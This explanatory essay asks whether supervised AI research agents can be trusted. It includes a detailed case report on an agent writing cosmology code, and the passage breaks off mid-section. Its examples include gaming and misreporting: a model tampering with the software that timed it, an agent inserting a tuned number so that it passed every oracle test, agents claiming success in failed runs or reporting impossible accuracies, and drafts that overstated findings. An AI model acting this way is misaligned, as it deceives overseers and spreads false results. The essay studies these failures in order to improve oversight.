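# Can AI agents be trusted to do supervised scientific research, and does supervision matter more than model capability?

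## AI research agents, supervision and the claim in dispute

An AI research agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps of a research task, using tools such as code, search and laboratory software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, a research agent works from a goal. It writes a program, runs it, reads the output and decides what to try next, and it may continue for hours before drafting a paper about the results. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent if it chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research, but not if a person drives every step by prompting.

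*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents have progressed furthest in machine learning and other computational fields, where experiments run in software and people can check them easily. Usually a person directs the agent or checks its work. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the results, and about whether their reliability depends more on the model or on how people supervise it.

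### One project, from question to paper

A project at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, shows how people and agents divide the work. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) used a development version of their agent system to study Error Diffusion, an old method for training neural networks. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, in which the error at the output travels back through the layers and each connection gets its own correction. Error Diffusion instead broadcasts an error signal across the network, and each connection changes according to that signal and the activity at its two ends.

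The human researchers chose to ask whether the method could handle harder problems than the two-way classification in its early demonstrations. They also chose the benchmarks and wrote the first rubrics, which set the conditions a valid solution had to meet. One rubric banned hidden use of automatic differentiation, the software technique behind backpropagation. Without that ban, an agent could have scored well by using backpropagation, which the project set out to avoid.

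The agents then took over. In the released version of the system, an ideation agent reads the results so far and writes a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, with a plan and rubrics. It is not allowed to run experiments. An execution agent writes variants of the program, runs them within a fixed budget and scores them. A variant replaces the current best program only if it passes the correctness checks and scores higher. Several pairs of agents work in parallel and share their conclusions.

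In the Error Diffusion project, this search produced a way to route errors from many output categories to the units inside the network. After further adjustments, the method reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs. Ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) showed that the adjustments mattered to different degrees on the two sets.

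The researchers then intervened again and moved the best program to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and reward. They prepared the simulated environments and added another rubric. The agents adapted the method again, and it did about as well as standard baselines on several control tasks, though less consistently on others.

The agents' draft of the paper overstated how well the new method performed. It said the method "significantly exceeds" a standard one, which the researchers changed to "performs on par with". They also checked that the code tested the intended hypotheses and that the tables and figures matched the code's output, and they added statistical analyses. They looked up every reference, cut several that did not support the sentences citing them, and added missing ones, including the original work on Error Diffusion, which survives only on an archived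 web page. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk after reviewers gave it one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject.

Lange and colleagues found that, before submission, people inserted text amounting to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%, so most of the wording came from the agents. But word counts are a poor guide to how much the checking mattered, since replacing "significantly exceeds" with "performs on par with" changes only a few words but removes a finding.

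### Model, scaffold, protocol and expertise

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) used archived data from ALEPH, a detector at the LEP collider, to measure the shape of the particle sprays from electron–positron collisions. AI agents wrote all of the analysis code and drafted most of the paper. Four things shape a result like this one, and discussions of AI in science often conflate them. This project makes them easier to tell apart.

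The model is the language model that the agent runs on, in this case Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's models. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and automatic checks. Badea and colleagues used two scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, which let a model edit files and run programs. Model capability is what the model can do on a task when the scaffold and the supervision stay fixed.

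The supervision protocol is the set of rules, tests, logs, checkpoints and escalation triggers that people use to direct and check an agent. At a checkpoint, the agent stops until a person approves or corrects its work. An escalation trigger is a condition for bringing in a person, such as several sessions without progress. In the ALEPH project, a physicist had to approve five kinds of decision, among them which collisions to include and how to interpret the result.

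Supervisor expertise is the subject knowledge that a particular supervisor brings, as distinct from the written protocol. The protocol required the physicists to inspect certain plots for detector faults. In one plot they found a local excess of events, which they traced to a region of the detector. Knowing when an oddity like that deserves a closer look is expertise, and Badea and colleagues count it among the judgments that "cannot yet be reduced to formal specifications alone". Another laboratory could quickly copy their sign-off rules, but it would have to hire or train people who know what to look for. The team hopes to turn some of this knowledge into checks written in code, which would make it part of the protocol.

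The border between scaffold and protocol is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because both can contain automatic tests. The system described in *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a registry of every number its experiments produce and rejects a draft if a number in the results section does not match the registry. That check comes with the software, so it belongs to the scaffold. If the people running a project write a test and make passing it a condition for accepting that project's results, the test belongs to the protocol, even though a computer runs it.

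Someone who compares AI systems without separating the model from the scaffold can credit one with what the other did. Lange and colleagues tried to separate their effects by running their system on five research tasks with four different underlying coding tools. Changing the model affected the results more than changing the tool, which made only minor differences when the model stayed the same. They measured results by the score an automated reviewer gave each finished paper, which they treat as a stand-in for perceived quality, not as evidence that the science is correct. The comparison covers only models and coding tools, not human supervision.

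### From full autonomy to approval of every step

Full autonomy means that no person intervenes between the initial brief and the final output. The Agentic Scientist can also work this way. In one fully autonomous run, Lange and colleagues gave it a published paper on adapting language models to documents, along with the paper's code. The system then went through 40 rounds of ideas and experiments and wrote its own paper.

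Even when an AI system is fully autonomous within a run, people can still choose between runs. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) did not edit the manuscripts from an earlier system, The AI Scientist, but they filtered its outputs at each stage and picked three papers to send to reviewers. That filtering is a form of supervision, and a reader who sees only the chosen papers learns little about the typical one.

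In the middle of the range, the agent stops at a few checkpoints. AutoResearchClaw divides research into 23 stages, and its "Gate-Only" mode pauses at three of them: literature screening, experiment design and the final quality review. Its "CoPilot" mode involves the researcher at six decision points, including the choice of hypothesis. The system also pauses a run when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. This threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules the agent. Some researchers call this middle range "vibe researching", which *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) defines as research where a person supplies direction and critical evaluation while agents do the labour.

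At the far end, a person approves every step. AutoResearchClaw also has a mode that requires explicit approval at all 23 stages. Claude Code can require approval for much smaller steps. In its manual setting, once the default, it asks before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An automatic mode has since become the default on most plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the manual prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure does not show that people missed anything. Still, a person can approve every step without checking each one.

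How often a person intervenes is also separate from who makes the final decision on whether a result is valid. The survey *AutoResearch AI* sorts systems into five levels, from L0 (people do everything) to L4 (routine research is completed without them), according to who controls the workflow, carries it out, validates the results and bears responsibility. The AI Scientist handles every step from idea to manuscript, but the survey puts it at L2, "human-verified, AI-executed", alongside ordinary coding agents, because people still have to decide whether its results are valid.

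### Trustworthy, publishable and passing tests

Output is trustworthy when the error rate among accepted results is low enough for how people use it. This rate is the share of results passed by supervisors that are wrong, and it differs from the agent's raw error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent produces 100 results, of which 30 are wrong, and its supervisors reject 40, including 27 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 they accept, 3 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted results is 5%, compared with the agent's raw rate of 30%. They have also rejected 13 correct results. Supervisors can always lower the error rate among accepted results by rejecting more, so the rate means little without some account of the correct results lost.

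How low an error rate must be depends on the use. A rate of 5% might be fine for a list of ideas to test in the laboratory but unacceptable for software that hundreds of other analyses will rely on. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* similarly argues that the right level of automation depends on how much harm errors do, and that errors in science can spread through the literature and persist.

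A paper can meet the standard for publication and still have problems in its code. In 2025, reviewers for a machine learning workshop judged a manuscript from The AI Scientist and scored it above the acceptance threshold. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that when the system's developers inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. Such overlap can inflate accuracy because the network may have been trained on the answers.

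Human research has these problems too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by groups of agents, notes that human peer review catches fewer errors than people tend to assume. It cites a 2018 study whose researchers requested data and code for 204 papers from the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26% of them. A result that nobody can reproduce may still be correct, since the data may just be unavailable. Agents add speed and the ability to write a confident paper around almost any result. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes tests in which the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues gave the same Sakana system data with so much added noise that 95% accuracy was impossible. The system reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%.

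Passing tests isn't enough either. Software projects often rely on oracle tests, which automatically compare an agent's output with reference results taken to be correct. An oracle test can check only the cases it contains, and an agent may find a way to pass it without serving its purpose. Gaming a test or metric in this way is called specification gaming. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a cosmology case in which an agent inserted a tuned number that passed every oracle test but corresponded to nothing in the theory.

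### The claim, and three things it could mean

Nguyen, a physicist who supervised an AI agent as it built cosmology software, claims that the trustworthiness of the agent's output depended mainly on the design of the supervision protocol, not on model capability. Nguyen makes this claim only about that project and leaves open whether it holds for other projects, supervisors and fields.

The claim is that the protocol made the difference, but the physicist also supplied knowledge of physics that no written rule contained. The protocol, the physicist's expertise and the model could therefore each explain the result. Evidence that supervision as a whole made the difference does not yet show whether a laboratory should write better rules or find a better supervisor.

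"Matters more" is also ambiguous, in a way that I think accounts for a good part of the disagreement.

The claim that supervision matters more than model capability can be a claim about what explains the failures in a given project. The evidence for that is a detailed record of the project that traces each error to its source and to whatever caught it or failed to catch it. But an error can have more than one explanation. For example, a rule requiring a check for overlap would have caught the overlapping training and test data, and a more careful model might never have produced the overlap. A record of what happened cannot show which explanation matters more. That would require rerunning the project with a different model under the same supervision, and then with the original model under different supervision.

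The claim that supervision matters more than model capability can also be about which of the two yields more when improved, which is what a laboratory with a limited budget wants to know. Testing this version takes experiments that improve each factor separately and measure the change in the error rate among accepted results. A record of past failures isn't enough, because the cause of most past errors may be expensive to fix. The experiments also need to measure both improvements on a common scale, such as money or hours of a supervisor's time, since "one better model" and "one better protocol" are not comparable units. The answer will also depend on the starting point. A team with no tests probably has more to gain from its first test than a team with a thorough protocol has from its fiftieth.

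Finally, the claim can be about substitution, meaning whether good supervision can make up for a weak model, or a strong model for poor supervision. Testing this requires running weak and strong models under both weak and strong supervision, rather than improving one factor at a time, and checking whether either mixed case reaches an error rate low enough for the intended use. The experiment also has to record how many correct results the supervisor accepts and how many hours people work. Otherwise, supervision could appear to make up for a weak model when the supervisor had actually rejected nearly everything or done the research personally.

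## Arguments for each side, and how supervision and capability combine

### The case for supervision

An agent can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, as Nguyen's agent did with the tuned number that passed every test. Better record-keeping does not solve this problem. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system that accepts a number in a report only if it appears in the cited output. This shows where the number came from, but a faulty program also produces output, and the system accepts its numbers too if the other checks miss the fault.

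Agents can write their own tests, but an agent that misunderstands a problem may build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found this in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. They used language models to classify what went wrong with the agents' checks in 249 runs where the agents submitted wrong code. The tests covered too little in 73.1% of the runs and shared an error with the code in 28.5%. A supervisor who knows the subject approaches the problem separately and may not make the same mistake.

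However, this supports having an independent checker, which need not be a person. Hamdi and colleagues also tried a pair of agents, one writing the code and the other testing it from the task description without seeing the source. They estimated that the pair would succeed on three attempts in a row 88.8% of the time, while no agent working alone exceeded 78.8%. The pair used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers did not test either model alone, so some of the gain may come from the models rather than from the scaffold that separates the roles.

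In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that AI agents cannot be held accountable in the way human scientists can. Mo starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) and justification (how others evaluate it). Human scientists often cannot explain how they arrived at an idea, but their colleagues can question them, and they lose credibility if their answers are unreliable. An agent has no reputation to protect, nobody can sanction it, and its account of its reasoning may not match what it did. Mo proposes automatically logging everything an agent does and naming a person responsible for verifying each contribution.

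Accountability does not guarantee correct results. Mo cites a 2015 project that replicated only 36% of a set of psychology studies, all by researchers with reputations to lose. Accountability also matters less when a result can be checked in another way. DeepMind's neural networks suggested patterns in knot theory, but mathematicians then proved the theorems, so the results did not depend on the networks being accountable.

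Still, an agent may knowingly cheat. Mo describes a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to speed up a program, tampered with the software that timed it. When METR asked whether this was what the user wanted, o3 answered no all ten times. Such cheating was 43 times more common when agents could see how the test scored them. This favours supervision, because hiding the scoring code changes the protocol and doesn't require a better model.

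Some scientists object to delegation on broader grounds. Hosseini (2026) argues in *Does science need autonomous AI?* that people who only verify the output of autonomous systems could lose control over what counts as science. Stevance writes in *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it* that a scientist who sees something work should ask why, and then try to make it fail. On this view, people have to set the standard of evidence, because optimising for a score does not require a system to check whether the score measures the right thing.

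But people can set a standard without applying it to every result. In the Error Diffusion project at Sakana AI, researchers wrote the rule against hidden backpropagation, and software could then enforce it thousands of times. Hosseini's argument also gives little support to the claim that good supervision makes agents trustworthy, because Hosseini does not want autonomous agents even under human supervision and would rather use AI to check research done by humans.

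### The case for capability

Nobody has to catch an error that an agent never makes. This especially helps with errors that nobody foresaw, since rules and tests cover only the problems their writers had in mind. Hamdi and colleagues gave 15 models the same 17 finite element tasks, with one attempt at a time and no chance to run the code. The share of correct programs ranged from 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Nobody supervised the models, so supervision cannot explain the gap.

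Better models also fix more of their own mistakes. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on 89 command-line tasks and replayed the runs to check whether each agent's first complete solution was right. When its own checks exposed a flaw in a wrong solution, GPT-5.5 fixed it 75% of the time, compared with 24% for the small open model Qwen3.5-9B.

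However, a model that is good at a task is not always good at checking it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best finite element code, but only about half of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tests. More reasoning does not always help either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents reported success in failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained specifically to reason.

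The same study also has evidence for supervision. False reports of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer's ability to check the outcome may not explain the whole gap.

The other main argument for capability is that people are slow. Stevance, who works with a survey that photographs the sky every night, estimates that comparing one night's images by eye would take a year. METR found that the length of task an agent can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Mo extrapolates that if people's capacity to check work stays constant, the gap between agents' output and that capacity would grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. This is better read as a warning than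 a forecast, because it assumes that longer tasks mean more work to check and that checking tools do not improve.

People may also fail to understand what they are checking. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wang and Wang in which people guided a coding agent after seeing only what its programs produced. The agent completed no full tasks. Many different bugs can cause the same visible fault, so describing the fault did not show which bug to fix. When the feedback also drew on the code, the agent made progress again. Ding and colleagues conclude that the strength of a human check is limited by how much of the work the person can see.

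The best answer to both points is that supervisors do not have to read everything. Mo suggests checking all results automatically, having people inspect a random sample and anything unusual, and fully reviewing claims where an error would do serious harm. A random sample also lets supervisors estimate how often the agent is wrong, which they cannot do by inspecting only suspicious results. Wang and Wang's experiment shows that changing what supervisors see can matter even when the model stays the same. But sampling works only if an expert who looks closely can tell whether a result is correct, and a larger sample will not help where no expert can.

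### How the two combine

A small formula shows how these arguments fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a result is right before anyone checks it, *s* the chance that supervisors accept a right result, and *d* the chance that they catch a wrong one. A result is right and accepted with probability *ps*. It is wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Dividing the second by the first gives the odds that an accepted result is wrong:

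wrong-to-right odds = (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (*ps*)

The error rate among accepted results is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *ps*]. The table applies this to 1,000 results, with *s* = 0.95 throughout. The inputs are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Case | *p* | *d* | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Error rate among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
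| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 570 | 200 | 26% |
| Better model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 760 | 100 | 12% |
| Better supervision | 0.6 | 0.8 | 570 | 80 | 12% |
| Better model, errors harder to spot | 0.8 | 0.2 | 760 | 160 | 17% |

The better model and the better supervision reduce the error rate by about the same amount, but the better model is more useful because it also produces 190 more correct results. A laboratory that made both improvements, with *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.8, would have an error rate of 5%.

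Upgrading the model can make accepted results less reliable, even though the model is wrong less often, because its errors can be harder to spot. In the last row, supervisors catch only 20% of the better model's errors, yet the laboratory's error rate still falls from 26% at the starting point to 17%. It would fall to 21% even if they caught none. But if a laboratory already had the better supervision, which caught 80% of the old model's errors, switching to the better model and catching only 20% would raise its error rate from 12% to 17%.

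A drop that large is possible, at least when models do the checking. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that one model caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers to mathematics problems, but only 17% of a stronger model's. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones can build a consistent argument on an early mistake. Those models are now old, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer ones. Model reviewers could readily recognise a small model's wrong answers that had passed automatic tests, but were much worse at recognising those of two more advanced models.

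Even so, the solutions that pass checking can be right more often with the stronger model, as Luo and colleagues found when they measured how well agents check themselves. Qwen3.5-9B caught 70% of its wrong first solutions, while GPT-5.5 caught only 50%. But GPT-5.5 was right at the first attempt far more often (49% against 12%), so 64% of the solutions that passed its own checks were right, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B. In the formula, the rise in *p* outweighed the fall in *d*.

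Supervisors can also raise *d* at the expense of *s*. In a benchmark of the astrophysics system, an AI reviewer let through only one of 47 defects that had passed the automatic checks, but it also rejected 40 of 69 pieces of work with no defect. The work it accepts is likely to be sound, but at that rate a laboratory would lose more than half of its good work or spend time recovering it.

The formula is closely related to the one the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used in 2005 to argue that most published research findings are false. Ioannidis began with the odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it, then asked how much a positive result should change them. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI output that looks convincing. In the notation used here, the odds that an accepted result is right are *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *s*/(1 − *d*).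 The second factor measures how strongly acceptance indicates that a result is right. If supervisors accept right and wrong results equally often, it equals 1 and acceptance provides no evidence. In the last row of the table it is about 1.2, so acceptance raises the chance that a result is right only from 80% to 83%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa give a hypothetical example of how much the choice of check can change this factor. Some AI systems use brain activity to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. If judges ask only whether the reconstruction looks realistic, they might accept 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones, which gives a factor of about 1.06. If they must instead use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of 100, they might succeed 90% of the time with genuine reconstructions and 1% with spurious ones. That raises the factor to 90 without any change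 to the AI system or its output.

Neither capability nor supervision matters more in general. Either can bring the error rate close to zero if it is good enough, and which one reduces errors at a lower cost depends on how good each already is and the price of improving it. The formula treats them as separate, but in real projects each can affect the other. A checkpoint early in a project can stop a bad design and so raise *p*, while a model that writes good tests raises *d*. *d* also doesn't distinguish errors caught by a written protocol from those caught by an expert's knowledge.

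Errors can also be related. One wrong assumption may spoil a hundred results that all pass the same test, and a second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, found that missing steps in an argument were the hardest errors for both people and models to notice.

Supervisors' time is limited too, and Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, work out how to divide it. In their economic model, a researcher splits a fixed amount of effort between a checkpoint on one block of work and general oversight of the whole project. The best share for the checkpoint is

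λ = (1/*a*) ln(*cna*/*g*)

where *n* is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces for that block, *c* is how closely their quality clusters, *a* is how productive effort is at the checkpoint, and *g* is how productive it is in general oversight. More candidates call for more effort at the checkpoint. If *cna* is no larger than *g*, the best share is zero. Zhu and colleagues call this case full automation, but the researcher still spends all the available effort on general oversight, so the calculation does not show when people could stop supervising altogether.

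The best division of the researcher's effort does not depend on how familiar the language model is with the task, because familiarity raises the quality of the output in the same proportion however the effort is divided. But Zhu and colleagues predict that checkpoints prevent the most failures on unfamiliar tasks, where unsupervised work is more often below an acceptable standard. Both conclusions depend on the assumed equations. If better models make errors that are harder to find at a checkpoint, the best division of effort would depend on the model.

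### Why the answer may differ by field

The value of *d* depends partly on what kinds of check a field has. Ding and colleagues rank checks from strongest to weakest, by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass with a false claim. The last column gives an example of what each check can miss.

| Rank | Check | Where researchers use it | What it can miss |
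|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| 2 | Executable tests | Scientific code | A right number from a wrong mechanism |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | Automated laboratories | Why the result occurred |
| 4 | Cited sources | Literature reviews | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
| 5 | Learned scores and other proxies | Automated research loops | A high score without a true result |
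| 6 | Expert judgment | Work shared by people and AI | Faults in steps the expert cannot see |
| 7 | Agreement among agents, or logs | Teams of agents | Errors that the agents share |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | Self-review | The model's own blind spots |

Expert judgment ranks below an automatic test because persuasive writing can lead an expert to accept a wrong paper, but it has no effect on a test's result. The ranking reflects how much a pass can be trusted, not how much of the claim the check covers. An expert can also consider whether a test measures the right thing, which running the test does not show.

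The bottom of the ranking follows from a point that Kamitani and Shirakawa make with information theory. Once researchers have recorded their data, rewriting cannot add information about the world. A model that grades its own paper adds none either, unless it consults something new, such as another measurement or an independent calculation. The same is true when several copies of a model agree with each other.

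One project may need several kinds of check. Ding and colleagues describe an astronomy agent that decides where to point a telescope and then interprets the spectrum. Follow-up observations can show whether the agent pointed the telescope well, but nothing in the system checks its interpretation. They warn that a strong check on one part of a project can make the rest seem more credible than it is.

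In mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, *d* is close to 1 once people have agreed on the statement to prove. Weak and strong models then have almost the same error rate among accepted proofs, and capability mainly determines how many proofs they produce. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

Scientific software often has good tests, but someone has to choose them, so improving the protocol can quickly improve the results. Nguyen could compare the agent's output with an established program, which may help explain why the protocol mattered so much in that project. Researchers whose questions no existing program can answer have to rely more on limiting cases, physical laws and expertise.

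In laboratory science, an experiment can contradict an agent's report, however confident. But using instruments takes time, and they measure only what people built them to measure. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them.

The problem is hardest when the decisive check does not exist yet. For example, nobody can test an agent's prediction of a clinical trial's outcome until the trial has run. Experts can confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the reasoning is coherent, but the prediction may still be wrong. A more capable model might make fewer such errors, but supervisors cannot directly measure *p* until the outcomes arrive. Until then, they cannot confirm that the model has improved or decide how far to relax their checks.

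## A detailed case report: a physicist supervising an agent that wrote cosmology code

The disputed claim comes from a project Nguyen supervised in spring 2026. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, wrote about 2,100 lines of cosmology software called CLAX-PT. Nguyen published the code and its development log, so outsiders can check parts of the account.

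CLAX-PT predicts how galaxies cluster. It outputs power spectra, curves that give the strength of clustering at each scale. Cosmologists compare these curves with surveys of the sky to work out what the universe contains and how fast it expands. The program starts from a simple theory in which ripples in the density of matter grow independently, then adds the first correction for how they affect each other. An established program, CLASS-PT, already did this, and the agent's version matched nine of its spectra to within about 1%.

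The point of writing another program was to make it differentiable, meaning it also calculates how much each prediction would change if a parameter changed slightly. Researchers fitting many parameters at once can use these slopes to search much faster.

### The supervision protocol

Nguyen adapted the protocol from an Anthropic project in which agents wrote a C compiler. The oracle tests came before the code they were meant to check. These tests used CLASS-PT as the reference, so after each change the agent could see whether its results were getting closer to the reference's, without waiting for a person.

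The agent also kept a changelog, a shared file of what each session had tried and what had failed. A new session does not remember earlier ones, so without such a record it will repeat their failed approaches, as Mishra-Sharma (2026) explains in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*. The changelog worked well for small problems. On day 3, for example, the agent fixed an error in the spacing of the points at which it sampled a curve, and no later session revisited that error.

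The tests printed only short results because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. Several sessions could run in parallel on separate parts of the work. A written rule banned "fudge factors", numbers inserted only to make the output match the reference. The tests also covered several sets of assumed values for parameters such as the density of matter, because a program can match the reference for one set through tuning or luck.

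Otherwise the physicist stepped in only after several sessions without progress, and the protocol did not initially specify how many. Nguyen developed the practices during the project, and the paper recommends a stricter protocol than the one the agent worked under for most of it.

### Fifteen logged events

Nguyen documented 15 events and classified each by who resolved it. According to the abstract, the agent resolved ten alone, the physicist sped up the resolution of two more, and the agent could not resolve the other three. The appendix describes the events in enough detail to regroup them.

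| Problem | Events | Who resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the code, such as a matrix stored in the wrong order | 9 | The agent, using the oracle tests |
| A test that gave misleading results where a curve crossed zero | 1 | The agent, by changing the test |
| Terms of the wrong size | 2 | The agent, after the physicist noticed the size |
| A tuned number, logged once when the agent added it and once when it came out | 2 | The physicist rejected it and the agent replaced it |
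| A structure that could not represent the physics | 1 | The agent, after the physicist named the missing concept |

The two errors of size show how an expert can help without solving the problem. Cosmologists often measure distances in units that include *h*, which is about 0.67 and represents the expansion rate of the universe. The agent had wrongly divided one term by *h*², making it about 2.2 times too large. Comparing the shapes of curves misses this kind of error, because the curve still rises and falls in the right places. The physicist noticed that the size was wrong, and the agent could then solve the problem itself.

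The paper's classification is not fully consistent. The abstract's ten autonomous fixes include the change to the misleading test. In the appendix, Nguyen counts that change separately and still arrives at ten, which is possible only if the agent's introduction of the tuned number counts as an autonomous event. By either count, the agent fixed nine bugs in the code on its own.

A second pass rebuilt the table from the development log without using the first version, and the two versions agreed on who had resolved 12 of the 15 events. But no independent person did the second pass. The log also recorded the fixes but not who had proposed them, so the attributions depend on the physicist's memory, checked against the agent's review of its session logs.

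The list leaves out some known approximations and everything fixed after the first release. More importantly, it includes only errors that someone found, so it cannot show how many remained in the accepted code or give an error rate for accepted results.

Counting events also doesn't show how much time each one took. Most of the bugs took few sessions, but the agent spent 33 of the 57 sessions on a design that could not work.

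### Thirty-three sessions with the wrong structure

In the early universe, sound waves travelled through hot gas and left a slight excess of pairs of galaxies about 500 million light years apart. In a power spectrum, this distance appears as a series of small wiggles called baryon acoustic oscillations, or BAO. Matter has drifted since then, which blurs the distance and damps the wiggles.

The damping depends on direction because of how astronomers measure distance. They infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from Earth also changes the redshift. On large scales, this multiplies the galaxy's apparent displacement along the line of sight by 1 + *f*, where *f* measures how fast cosmic structure is growing. Displacements across the line of sight are unaffected.

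The wiggles therefore shrink by a factor of exp[−*k*²*D*(μ)]. Here *k* is larger for smaller scales, and μ is the cosine of the angle between the line of sight and the direction of the ripple. The amount of damping is

*D*(μ) = [1 + *f*(2 + *f*)μ²]Σ² + *f*²μ²(μ² − 1)δΣ²

where Σ² is the damping from drift alone and δΣ² is a correction that appears only when motion distorts the distances. *Infrared Resummation for Biased Tracers in Redshift Space* (2018) contains the original derivation. The formula is now standard: Kobayashi and Akitsu (2026) use it in *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum* and show that a separate line of argument leads to the same result.

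Across the line of sight, μ is 0 and the damping is Σ². Along it, μ is 1, the last term vanishes, and the damping is (1 + 2*f* + *f*²)Σ², or (1 + *f*)²Σ². For *f* = 0.7, that is 2.9 times the damping across the line of sight. At angles in between, the last term is negative and slightly reduces the damping.

The agent's code assumed equal damping in all directions, and adjusting coefficients could not fix this. Suppose *k*²Σ² is 0.1 at one scale and 0.5 at a smaller one, again with *f* = 0.7. At the larger scale, the wiggles keep 90% of their height across the line of sight and 75% along it. At the smaller scale, they keep 61% across it and 24% along it. The ratio between the two directions falls from 0.83 to 0.39, so a single coefficient that corrects the first scale will be wrong at the second. The ratio also changes with *f*, which depends on the assumed cosmology.

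The changelog did not expose the problem, because the agent tried something new in each session and recorded it faithfully, which looked like methodical progress. Although the changelog could keep the agent from testing the same coefficient twice, it couldn't show that no coefficient would work.

Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues (2020) had already published the solution in *Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS*, the paper that introduced CLASS-PT. It describes two ways of averaging over directions. Without damping, the dependence on angle is a simple polynomial, so the program can use averages worked out in advance. With damping, the program has to calculate the spectrum at many angles, damp each one by the right amount and then average numerically. They had also tried direction-independent damping in the correction terms. It left unwanted oscillations in some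 terms, but the error in others was 0.1% or less, and they kept the approximation in part of the program.

Nguyen reports that the agent had already mapped the CLASS-PT code but had followed the wrong branch of it. A general prompt to reconsider that choice did not help. The agent redesigned the program only when the physicist brought up anisotropic BAO damping, meaning that the wiggles fade by different amounts in different directions. The physicist contributed by recognising which published fact explained the agent's errors.

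A general prompt might fail here. Mishra-Sharma recommends a loop that asks an agent whether it has really finished each time it claims to be done. That can help when an agent stops too early, but Nguyen's agent was working steadily on a design, and nothing in its test results suggested that the design was impossible.

Still, the evidence that the general prompt failed is weak. This was one of three events on which the two classification passes disagreed. One pass recorded a failed prompt followed by a hint from physics, while the other recorded only the hint. The session transcripts had disappeared by the time Nguyen audited the project, so nobody can check how the prompt was worded. A more specific prompt that still contained no physics, such as one asking the agent to list the assumptions behind its chosen branch, might have worked better.

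Nguyen responded with a rule that a person reviews the work after about 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement. Nguyen estimates that this rule would have brought the physicist in at session 30 instead of session 56. That could have saved nearly half the project, if the physicist had spotted the cause as quickly at that point.

### The tuned value that passed every test

The problems continued after the redesign. The next day, according to the log, the agent added a coefficient of 0.27 that made the output agree with CLASS-PT.

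CLASS-PT multiplies the wiggles in the simple theory by e^(−*x*)(1 + *x*), where *x* is *k*²*D*(μ). Damping them by e^(−*x*) alone would count part of the effect of drifting matter twice, because the correction for interacting ripples already includes some of it. With the factor 1 + *x*, the multiplier is about 1 − *x*²/2 for small *x*. It has no term proportional to *x*, so that part of the effect comes only from the correction.

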